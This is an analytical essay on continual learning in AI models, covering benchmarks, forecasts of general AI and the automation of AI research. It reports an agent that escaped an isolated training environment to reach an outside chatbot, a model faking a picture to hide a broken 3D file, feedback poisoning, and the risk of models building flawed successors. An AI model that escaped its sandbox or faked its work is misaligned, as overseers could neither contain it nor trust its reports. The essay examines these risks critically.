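The next experiment tested whether a system could learn facts that had changed without disturbing those that hadn't. The researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and trained each system in three stages, with 500 changed facts per stage. They scored each answer by how many words it shared with the correct one.

At first, the results seemed to show serious damage. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA scored highest on changed facts, reaching 0.24 in the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GEPA also chose its instructions by testing them on a set that included changed facts, which may have inflated its results. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model on changed facts without lowering its score on unchanged ones.

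But many of the "changed facts" were only changes in Wikipedia's formatting. The appendix reports a cleaner version of the test, which removed these and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. In this version, SDFT no longer damaged unchanged facts and ordinary supervised training didn't either, but neither method learned the changes. SDPO's score on unchanged facts drifted only slightly. GRPO and SDPO improved, each reaching about 0.22 on changed facts in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. These results support the claim that reinforcement learning was best at updating facts, but not the claim that self-distillation corrupted old ones.

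Even 0.22 is a poor score. None of the eight methods looked up the current fact, which Lewis and colleagues' retrieval system could do. Storing 500 changed facts at 20 tokens each would take up only 10,000 tokens of context. External memory remains the obvious solution for facts like these, and the case for changing the weights depends on the need to learn skills.

A further experiment tested whether systems could accumulate weak evidence. They read companies' annual reports, year by year from 2015 to 2020, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GRPO got worse, probably because many of its rewards depended on luck, and the prompt methods failed on future years. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62 per cent. But when only one future year was left, the test had 50 reports, and random guessing would get at least 31 of them (62 per cent) right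 about 6 per cent of the time.

### Learning a chain of web tasks

The last experiment used tasks in web apps, where each step depended on the one before. In Gmail, for example, an agent might create a label, rename it, and then apply it to a particular email. A program checked the app after each step, and the agent had to get every step right.

Both of the methods tested here helped, as this table of success rates in Gmail shows:

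| System | One step | Three steps | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B after LoRA training | 60.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | Above zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The other method, an ACE playbook, raised a 32-billion-weight Qwen model's success rate on three-step tasks from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Since the two methods used different models, we can't tell from these results which is better. The smaller model also learned from a larger model's successful attempts, including 1,360 on the three-step tasks, not its own. ACE did learn from the agent's own attempts, but there was no separate set of test tasks. The results are good evidence that training can give a small model new skills, and weaker evidence that an agent can learn them on its own.

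### What an 8-billion-weight model can show

Experiments on a model this small can show how a method fails, and this comparison provides good evidence that different kinds of change call for different methods. But such experiments are a poor basis for ranking the methods in larger models, as the researchers acknowledge. Using a small model probably hurts prompt methods most, because they depend on the model's ability to follow complicated instructions. By contrast, the frozen systems that learned from their own history in Continual Learning Bench used leading commercial models.

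Researchers also disagree about whether larger models forget more or less. Hou and colleagues cite work by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion weights, while Shenfeld and colleagues cite evidence that larger models with more pretraining are more robust to forgetting. Some of the measured loss may be recoverable. According to Hou and colleagues, a team led by Zheng found that a model sometimes keeps an ability but stops applying it to the task, and that freezing the lowest layers largely prevents this.

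These experiments also provide little evidence about the effects of months of updates. For the methods that trained all the weights, each stage lasted about 16 training steps, and the longest sequence had six stages. If the editor lost only 1 per cent of an old skill with each weekly update, the loss would be hard to detect at first, but after 26 updates only 77 per cent of the skill would remain.

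### Retraining from users' feedback

The systems in commercial use, such as Cursor's Composer, update their weights in batches. Google's Vertex AI lets customers adapt Gemini with LoRA, but the customers choose the training data.

Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, sells a service that automates more of this process. According to Inc. Russia, a customer chooses an open model and connects it to the applications its staff use. The service collects data on the model's performance and uses it to retrain the model automatically, so a doctor or lawyer doesn't need to know how to program. Its clients include Harvey, which uses it to train models in contract analysis, and Rogo, which uses it for valuing businesses. Sequoia led a $45 million investment in Trajectory at a valuation of $300 million. Thinking Machines Lab, Prime Intellect and Applied Compute offer competing services.

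Trajectory's service brings a firm closer to Patel's ideal than Composer does, because the firm's own feedback shapes its model. The investment and client list show that firms want the service, but not how much a client's model improves or what it forgets. The founders insist that people must keep control of the training, which they say makes it safer than AI systems that improve themselves without supervision. Because people control the training, the service is still a long way from an agent that decides for itself what to learn.

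### Poisoned feedback and private data

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* warns that the faster a model absorbs new information, the more easily someone could steer it towards false or harmful beliefs by planting data. A model for a single client is especially vulnerable because it gets so little feedback. If the producer makes thirty genuine corrections about silences and a disgruntled employee adds ten false ones, a quarter of the corrections are false. Ten false examples would hardly change a model that gets as much feedback as Cursor's Tab, but an organised attack on a shared model could affect every user.

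A bad lesson is also harder to remove from the weights than from a playbook. To remove it reliably, the firm would have to restore an earlier version of the model and repeat all the later training without the bad examples. This would require keeping old versions and a complete record of the training data.

Private data raises the same difficulty. If a developer trained one model on footage from hundreds of shows, material from an unreleased interview could turn up in work for a rival. Separate add-on weights for each client would reduce the risk, and the developer could delete them when the contract ended. But copies of the model could then no longer pool what they learned.

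### Safety tests on a model that keeps changing

When developers test a model before release, they assume that people will use the same model that passed. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that if models keep learning after deployment, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore", according to Transformer.

Training on harmless material can damage a model. Hou and colleagues cite TRACE, a benchmark on which training a model on a series of new tasks weakened its general skills, its ability to follow instructions and its safety training. A developer could include safety examples in replay, but would still have to check the result. If a full safety evaluation took a week and the model changed every five hours, about 34 new versions would appear before the first had been fully evaluated.

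A short test after each update would catch large changes but could miss changes in rare behaviour. Suppose an update raised the rate of a dangerous action from one in 10,000 requests to one in 1,000. A tester would need about 3,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the action even once. Occasional failures might be tolerable in the interview editor, but they would be much more worrying in an agent that controlled a company's servers.

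### OpenAI's ban on live internet access during training

In October 2026, OpenAI decided to train its most advanced models without access to the live internet. A month earlier, it had paused training after an agent in a supposedly isolated training environment reached an outside chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI then had other AI agents look for weaknesses in the few connections it had kept for services such as logging and authentication. In almost every service, they found vulnerabilities that gave them limited internet access.

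IANS reports that OpenAI acknowledged live access is useful for teaching models to browse, but said it could also let a capable, misaligned agent affect systems outside the company's control. The ban on live access will last until OpenAI thinks its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out different precautions for research, internal use and public release, with models confined to sandboxes during research. A model that learned while it worked for customers would be in training and in public use at the same time.

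This makes it hard to see how OpenAI could soon release an advanced model that learns by changing its weights as it acts in the world, as Sutton and Javed propose. The ban still allows slower learning from experience. With customers' permission, OpenAI could record a model's work, train a copy on the recordings in a sandbox, and release the copy after testing it. The delay would matter little to the interview show, whose producer sends comments only once a week.

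## Whether training carries over to work that cannot be simulated

As long as OpenAI keeps the live internet out of training, its most advanced models have to practise on recordings and imitations of the outside world. This works well for programming, because a developer can copy a software project exactly, but nobody can copy a lawsuit or an election. Whether models with fixed weights can do work that cannot be simulated depends on how far skills from simulated practice carry over to it.

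### Checkable and repeatable tasks

In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asks why models had improved so much faster at programming than at using a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Both are easy to check, since software can confirm that a program works or that an order went through. He accepts that models see less visual material in pretraining and that video fills the context window quickly, but he thinks people overlook what he calls grindability, the ability to run a great many attempts from exactly the same starting point. A thousand agents can each try to add the same feature to identical copies of a software project, but they can't all practise the same purchase on Amazon, because the site would detect and block them. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier version of the idea from Karpathy, who wrote that a practice environment must be resettable, efficient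 and rewardable.

Identical starting points make it easier to tell which actions worked. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, makes a group of attempts at one task and gives each attempt an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If three attempts in ten succeed and earn a reward of 1, each success has an advantage of about 1.5 and each failure about −0.65. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. All ten attempts are at the same task, so none scores higher because its task was easier.

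An election campaign does not allow such a comparison. Suppose one strategy wins a candidate 1 percentage point more of the vote than another, while local circumstances move the result by a standard deviation of 5 points. If someone could rerun an election under identical circumstances, one run of each strategy would reveal the difference. Across different elections, each strategy would need about 200 campaigns before the difference was twice its standard error. The United States holds 435 House races every two years, so comparing two strategies would take nearly all of them.

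Patel says the same of building a business, winning court cases and trading profitably for a day. The agent has to deal with the real world, the result may take months or years to arrive, and nobody can go back and change one decision to see whether it mattered. Psychotherapy has a related problem, because almost all recordings of sessions are unavailable for privacy reasons.

To separate skill from luck, a learner needs either many attempts at the same case or a very large number of similar cases. Cursor's Tab can't replay the requests it learns from, but it gets 400 million of them a day, so the differences between users average out. Patel's examples are hard for current training because they offer neither repeated attempts nor enough similar cases.

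### The bet on general skill

The AI companies are betting that enough varied training will teach a model to plan, recover from mistakes and learn from new information, so that it can pick up whatever else a task requires within a session. It wouldn't need to practise elections, for example, to help win one. Patel illustrates how capable such a model would have to be. In Texas in 1948, it would have to give better advice on winning a Senate seat than Lyndon Johnson, who won one that year. Given $100 million in 2002, it would have to be able to build SpaceX.

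Patel doubts that skills carry over that far. He cites Amodei's explanation that models get worse with long contexts because developers may train them on shorter ones than they later serve. Patel asks how office exercises could prepare a model to build a company if practice on short tasks doesn't prepare it for long ones. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark. It is weak evidence, because Amodei was describing a mismatch that developers can fix by training on longer inputs. Patel calls the matter an open empirical question.

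Whether training carries over to work that cannot be simulated depends on sample efficiency, because a new job offers few examples to learn from. A founder may get one chance to raise money from a particular investor. But a model's sample efficiency in training can differ from its sample efficiency within a session. The companies can accept very inefficient training if it produces a model that learns efficiently within a session. Evidence that models train inefficiently therefore doesn't refute the companies' bet that training will carry over. It does suggest that a model without the skills for a job won't acquire them through ordinary training on one employer's data.

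### How much people and models read

Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, another of Patel's essays from June 2026, quantifies the first kind. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many and perhaps a million times. Estimates of the human figure vary, but not by enough to close the gap. *AI Learning Efficiency* gives a deliberately extreme estimate of 105 million words by the age of four, and at that pace the total would still be under 500 million by 18.

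The comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain for learning over hundreds of millions of years. Patel replies that the human genome is only about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. Evolution could have supplied a good method of learning, but the genome is too small to hold the equivalent of trained weights. He also thinks evolution can't explain why an already pretrained model still needs so much help with each new skill. AI companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, including specialists in turning old documents into polished Word files. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, whereas GRPO may attempt it hundreds or thousands of times.

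It also leaves out the other senses. Patel estimates that sight, sound and touch would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which could shrink the gap to a few hundredfold. He answers that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent, so most of this sensory data can't be essential. That is a fair reply about any single sense, but it doesn't show that a child could do without all of them.

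Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain, with about 100 trillion synapses, may be 20 times the size of a leading model. But Patel calculates from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law that even infinitely many weights would reduce the data needed to reach the same loss only about tenfold. With the corrected constants, the reduction for a model like Chinchilla would be about sevenfold. The law describes only one way of training, so a better method might reduce the data further.

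A third omission is that training can be reused across users, which Patel accepts can make inefficient training worthwhile for common tasks. Reuse doesn't help with tasks for which the training data doesn't exist.

Some sceptics base their whole case against AGI in the next few years on data inefficiency. One of their examples is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. A professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much. These sceptics argue that having a skill includes adapting when opponents or clients change, and that a system that learns this slowly could never do so. Some top players think opponents who met AlphaStar repeatedly learned how to beat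 it.

However, AlphaStar is a poor guide to how language models learn within a session. Astra learned most levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than the median human tester, although its pretraining used data as inefficiently as any other model's. AI has also disproved the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry, after the same sceptics argued in late 2025 that language models had never produced a correct and original idea in any field. Models do use data inefficiently, but this has been a bad predictor of where they would stop improving.

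### Computer use in OSWorld 2.0

Developers can avoid Amazon's bot detectors by building their own copies of websites. *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark that XLANG Lab and its collaborators released in June 2026, uses copies of 31 services, including email, banking and team chat. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to follow a tutorial to file an expenses claim. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and react to a message that arrives halfway through. A simulated user answers any questions the agent asks.

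Each task has about 27 checkpoints. The full-completion score is the share of tasks on which the agent passes all of them, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes. Steel.dev collects the published results, some from the benchmark's creators and some from the companies that built the models:

| System | Who ran the test | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
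| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's creators | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI, a co-creator | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, a co-creator | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, on a subset of tasks | Not listed | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because an August release changed some tasks and their grading, and because the harnesses differ. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, lets its agent click, type and also run shell commands, while the main official baselines typically don't allow shell commands. The safest comparison is between the two Snorkel AI runs.

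Opus 4.8 finished a fifth of the tasks while passing only 55 per cent of checkpoints. If its errors fell at random, it would have had to pass 94 per cent to finish that many, so its errors must cluster in particular tasks. Agents on the benchmark did worst when they had to work out something that no screen displayed. They rarely failed at clicking or typing, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task and guessed instead of asking the user. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. An agent running a business would need to overcome all of these weaknesses.

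A model could have trained on close copies of this benchmark, because its creators released the tasks, the websites and recordings of agents at work. Nobody has shown that a particular company trained on this material, but any company could also have built its own imitations of the same common applications. Rising scores therefore support Patel's prediction that computer use would improve once developers could simulate it, but they are weak evidence that skills carry over to work nobody has simulated.

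### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. According to Scale AI, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety, the 240 projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours each. Human evaluators judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

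In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the table on 10 November with 41.3 per cent, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3 and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8. The top score has therefore doubled about every three months, and it can double only once more before reaching the 100 per cent limit.

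Some of the improvement came from better test conditions. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the July runs used stronger harnesses, gave agents up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent to criticise the work before submission. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the default. But these changes can't explain why models tested in the same month differed so much.

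These projects are repeatable, since a developer can give the same brief and files to a thousand copies of a model, but they are much harder to check automatically. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it against human verdicts on older models, but it was far too lenient on newer ones, passing 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work where people passed 6.3 per cent. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the finished room. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice, and training a model against a judge that didn't open it would teach the model to fake pictures.

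The rapid rise is therefore evidence that models can improve at work that only a person can properly judge. It is weaker evidence that they can improve at unfamiliar work. Even if no model trained on these 240 projects, logos, advertisements and reports are common tasks for which AI companies commission examples from experts. Agents do best on sound, images, reports and organising data, and still often fail at programming projects and at designs with many files that must be consistent with one another.

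The test also omits conversations with clients and projects that last for months. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on such tests would not imply the automation of whole professions, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. For the interview show, a similar test would be to have Fable 5.2 cut one episode from a clear brief. Fable 5.2 might do that as well as a professional and still not learn the producer's taste over 26 weeks.

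### Businesses and robots

A business has no fixed brief, and its customers react to what the agent does. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It sold some goods below cost and lost money. No model could have practised on this shop, though Claude's training data included plenty about retailing. The result is too old to be strong evidence about the models of late 2026. Andon Labs also has a simulated version, Vending-Bench, in which an agent orders stock and sets prices for a vending machine. Developers could train a model on thousands of copies of the simulation, so a high score there can't show that the skill would carry over to real customers.

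According to thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the business professor Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business. Even a profit would be hard to interpret because, like the result of a single election, it would be only one outcome. Separating the model's skill from a lucky choice of market would take many real businesses, with people running similar ones for comparison.

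Robots provide more direct evidence that skills carry over. thezvi quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 controls physical robots much better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks for which it had no explicit training. Anthropic filmed robots solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap under the model's control. Fable 5.2 also beat most specialised robot-control systems on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. Patel had used robotics as his clearest example of a field held back by slow learning, so these results count against his argument. But "no explicit training" is Anthropic's own description, and it doesn't specify how much related material the model had seen. Unscrewing a cap also gives immediate feedback, and the robot can usually try again.

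### Why success in mathematics and programming doesn't settle the matter

In OpenAI's September announcement, GPT-6 Astra scores 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, but only a partial score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0. The scores measure different things, but the gap would have surprised people who, like Patel, expected an AI that was good at mathematics to be good at everything else. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, a conversation with the maker of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, Patel recalls asking Sanderson three years earlier whether a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would amount to AGI. Sanderson predicted that it would be just another benchmark. Sanderson now explains that contestants, too, can train for many olympiad problems, and that AI solved one geometry problem in 19 seconds by a form of brute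 force.

Mathematics and programming are both checkable and repeatable, so success in them can't show which property a field needs, or whether a model can succeed in a field that has neither. Mathematics is the more extreme case because software such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, while no comparable checker exists for business plans. Sanderson points out that a developer could therefore leave a system exploring mathematics for ten years without anyone looking at its work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in formal language in 30 hours.

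Sanderson thinks that when a model solves a famous problem, how it does so affects whether the same ability will be useful in other work. The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, might be solved by linking two fields that a model already knows. The physicist Freeman Dyson famously made such a link when he recognised a number theorist's formula as one that also described the energy levels of atomic nuclei. A model with very broad knowledge should be good at finding such links, but that isn't the skill firms hire video editors for. If the solution required a whole new theory, Sanderson would expect the ability behind it to affect the rest of the economy too.

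Even in mathematics, it is hard to train a model to produce new theories. Évariste Galois's work on equations in the early 1830s helped found group theory, which later became important in physics and cryptography. The mathematicians of his day rejected his papers, and the value of his ideas took roughly a century to become clear. Training a model on their judgments would have made it less likely to produce work like his.

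Slow feedback is a bigger obstacle than difficulty. Patel describes how the researcher Andy Matuschak and a collaborator tried to get language models to write good flashcards. They gave the best available model long instructions and trained open models with reinforcement learning, but the results remained poor. Patel suspects that the writer of a card has to imagine what a reader will be thinking three months later, when the card comes up for review. A model can write a thousand versions of a card in a minute, but it takes three months to find out whether one of them worked, and a reader who has tested one version can't give a fresh test of another because they have already studied the passage.

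## Forecasts that follow from each view

Most researchers expect AGI between 2027 and 2050, and only a few of their predictions about learning have nearly reached their dates, so forecasters wait a long time for feedback. The dates depend on what each forecaster thinks is missing. A forecaster who thinks frozen models only need more training can extend existing trends, while one who thinks they need a new way of learning also has to guess when a person or an AI system will find it.

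### Twelve forecasters and their definitions

Patel gave his dates in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast site, and Daniel Kokotajlo replied there with his own. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027* and belongs to the group behind it, the AI Futures Project, whose newest dates are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Transformer reported Douglas's forecast in January 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute polls AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, and published its latest figures in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions.

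| Forecaster | Date made | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | AI does a small firm's taxes, start to finish, as well as a competent manager could in a week | 50% by 2028 |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 50% by 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | Flexible learning on the job, as in Patel's definition | 50% by the end of 2028 |
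| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI, including agents that a firm would employ like people | About a decade away |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman | 5 to 20 years away |
| Douglas | By January 2026 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | During 2026 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | Continual learning solved | Good chance within a year or two |
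| LeCun, with Dupoux and Malik | 2026 | Broad autonomous learning | Probably decades away |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
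| Sutton | 2026 | His new learning algorithms work together in deep networks | Hopes for the next couple of years |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | As early as 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI good enough to replace all of a company's human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

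Much of the spread in the forecasts comes from differing definitions of AGI. The same website's two forecasts are four years apart because the second question has stricter criteria, including some work with physical objects. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is especially strict because it requires success in every occupation. If AI had an independent 99 per cent chance of mastering each of 100 occupations by a given year, its chance of mastering all of them would be only 37 per cent.

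Several of the forecasts are about a method and are little guide to when AGI will arrive. Sutton could have his algorithms working by 2028 and still need many years to build a useful agent with them. Karpathy thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from continual learning, according to Transformer, yet put AGI about ten years off. The AI Futures Project no longer gives a separate date for continual learning. But its forecast implies that some form of learning on the job could arrive by the end of 2027, because an AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would have to match a good video editor in the sixth month of a job.

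Patel's figures are the oldest in the table, and 2032 may no longer be his estimate. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi counted him in *Quickly, There's No Time* among the people who had since reconsidered their timelines.

### Douglas's forecast in December 2026

Douglas's forecast has a few weeks left, but on the narrow meaning of continual learning it has almost certainly failed. His employer, Anthropic, still doesn't update a model's weights after releasing it. Cursor retrains on its users' behaviour every few hours, but everyone gets the same model, and Cursor was already doing something similar for one narrow task when Douglas made the prediction. Beren Millidge, now chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, spoke to Patel (2026) in September for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. He still treated continual learning as a problem that researchers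 might fail to solve.

If continual learning is defined broadly to include lasting notes and skills, Douglas's forecast has partly come true. Agents now learn measurably from their own records, and Astra picked up unfamiliar games faster than most people. But the best early-2026 system in Continual Learning Bench achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement, which few employers would find satisfying. Anthropic may have a better method that it hasn't released, but outsiders can't count it in Douglas's favor until they can examine it.

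His other prediction for the year was that robotics would start working much faster than people expected. That prediction looks considerably better, because Fable 5.2 has controlled robots without being explicitly trained on them.

Douglas and Bricken had also told Patel in 2025 to expect reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. A user would say "Go do my taxes", and the agent would search email, Amazon orders and Slack messages, ask other people for missing invoices, check doubtful expenses with the user and file the return. Patel bet against this. He pointed out that an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and that nobody had computer-use data comparable to the text on the internet. OpenAI reports 72.6 per cent for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, but that score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks. The highest published rate for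 finishing whole tasks is 41.7 per cent, by Claude Fable 5.1. An agent that files tax returns has to finish the job, so Patel was probably right about 2026. His own forecast that agents will do a small firm's taxes by 2028 looks reasonable, though they could manage it sooner.

Patel's podcast offers a small test of his complaint that models can't learn his preferences. A sponsor's message on the September episode describes how his team uses Grok Bot, an AI agent from xAI. When an editor posts a rough cut, the bot matches Patel's notes to moments in the transcript, checks a file of his preferences and suggests edits and clips. An advertisement is poor evidence of how well the bot works, but this one describes a model that relies on stored notes without updating its weights, and the team still employs human editors.

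None of this does much to settle the argument between Patel and Kokotajlo. Suppose each had expected a constant yearly chance of a solution. Kokotajlo's date would then have implied a 74 per cent chance of no solution by the end of 2026, and Patel's an 86 per cent chance. The lack of a solution therefore favours Patel by a factor of less than 1.2. Even this overstates the evidence for Patel, because Kokotajlo expected most of the progress to come late.

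### Why Patel and Kokotajlo disagree by four years

In June 2025, Kokotajlo saw only one serious disagreement between his forecast and Patel's, over when AI would learn on the job. He expected AI to surpass human programmers in early 2028, a milestone he thought roughly corresponded to Patel's AI that could do a firm's taxes. Patel reasoned that seven years was a long time in AI, since GPT-1 had come out seven years earlier, and that researchers would probably find a way for AI to learn on the job by 2032. Kokotajlo thought that AI systems would be doing the research by then. He expected them to automate programming and then the rest of AI research, so that an innovation that seemed to be four years away would arrive later in 2028.

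He also expected the method to improve in stages. In *AI 2027*, a company trains its model further every week, and later every day, on more and more data from real jobs. After AI researchers have worked on the problem for a few months, a more elegant method replaces this crude one.

The two men mainly disagree about whether AI systems built on frozen models can discover, through their own research, what those models lack. The question has become easier to study since 2025, because AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does.

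### How much research AI companies have automated

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said its staff had moved from copying snippets out of a chatbot to using agents that write entire files. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Flags Risks Of Humans Losing Control Over AI Systems* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2024. In September, Anthropic added that, according to ratings made by its own models, Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February.

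The estimated gains are smaller for overall AI progress than for code output. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code, but those surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April, thought they were about four times as productive. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up in AI progress at 1.5 times or more. One would expect this pattern if coding is only part of the job. If writing code took up 60 per cent of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would take 47.5 per cent as long, making it about twice as fast. If coding took no time at all, the job would be two and a half times as fast.

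According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, investigators whom METR sent into Anthropic concluded in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, and they had seen no bottleneck that would stop it from increasing. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the most important part, from the public version, so outsiders can't check it.

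The acceleration is also hard to see in public data. On Epoch AI's index, the best public score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump, with Claude Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged trend. The case for a faster trend depends on Anthropic's unreleased models, which only Anthropic and METR can test.

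OpenAI says it has built an automated research intern that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of computing a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work. But agents still did little high-level planning, and people set the priorities and judged the results. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

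Other internal data suggest slower progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds figures from Google to OpenAI's and argues that models' performance on real work is falling further behind the forecasts every month. The essay uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures. METR's estimate is for Anthropic alone, so both could be right about the companies they cover.

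Anthropic has also warned prospective investors about the risk in its S-1, the registration statement for its stock-market listing. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warns that models which build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them. Anthropic takes recursive self-improvement seriously enough to disclose the risk, but the filing is poor evidence of when it will happen. Companies list unlikely risks in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a warning that a product may soon improve itself can also attract investors.

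### How METR's report changed the AI Futures Project's dates

Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's report that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. (METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of a twofold acceleration, and 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7.) Such a speed-up takes much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power and on waiting for experiments to finish. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November.

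The group's main forecast is for a "superhuman AI researcher". By this it roughly means AI so good that a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world with no AI. It used several methods to date this milestone:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste, its judgement about which experiments are worth running | July or September 2027 |
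| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on Epoch's index adds to productivity | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's computer model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent, because they all rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic. If METR's estimate is too high, several of them will be wrong in the same direction. When the group also required its model to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the model predicted a later date.

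The forecasts have moved a lot within a year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. (A company with an automated coder would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.) In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight change. Then, in November, Lifland's median for a superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Surprising evidence should change people's minds, but a median that moves three years after one report was never very firmly established. Zvi, who thinks the group should have updated months earlier, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

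### When research would speed itself up

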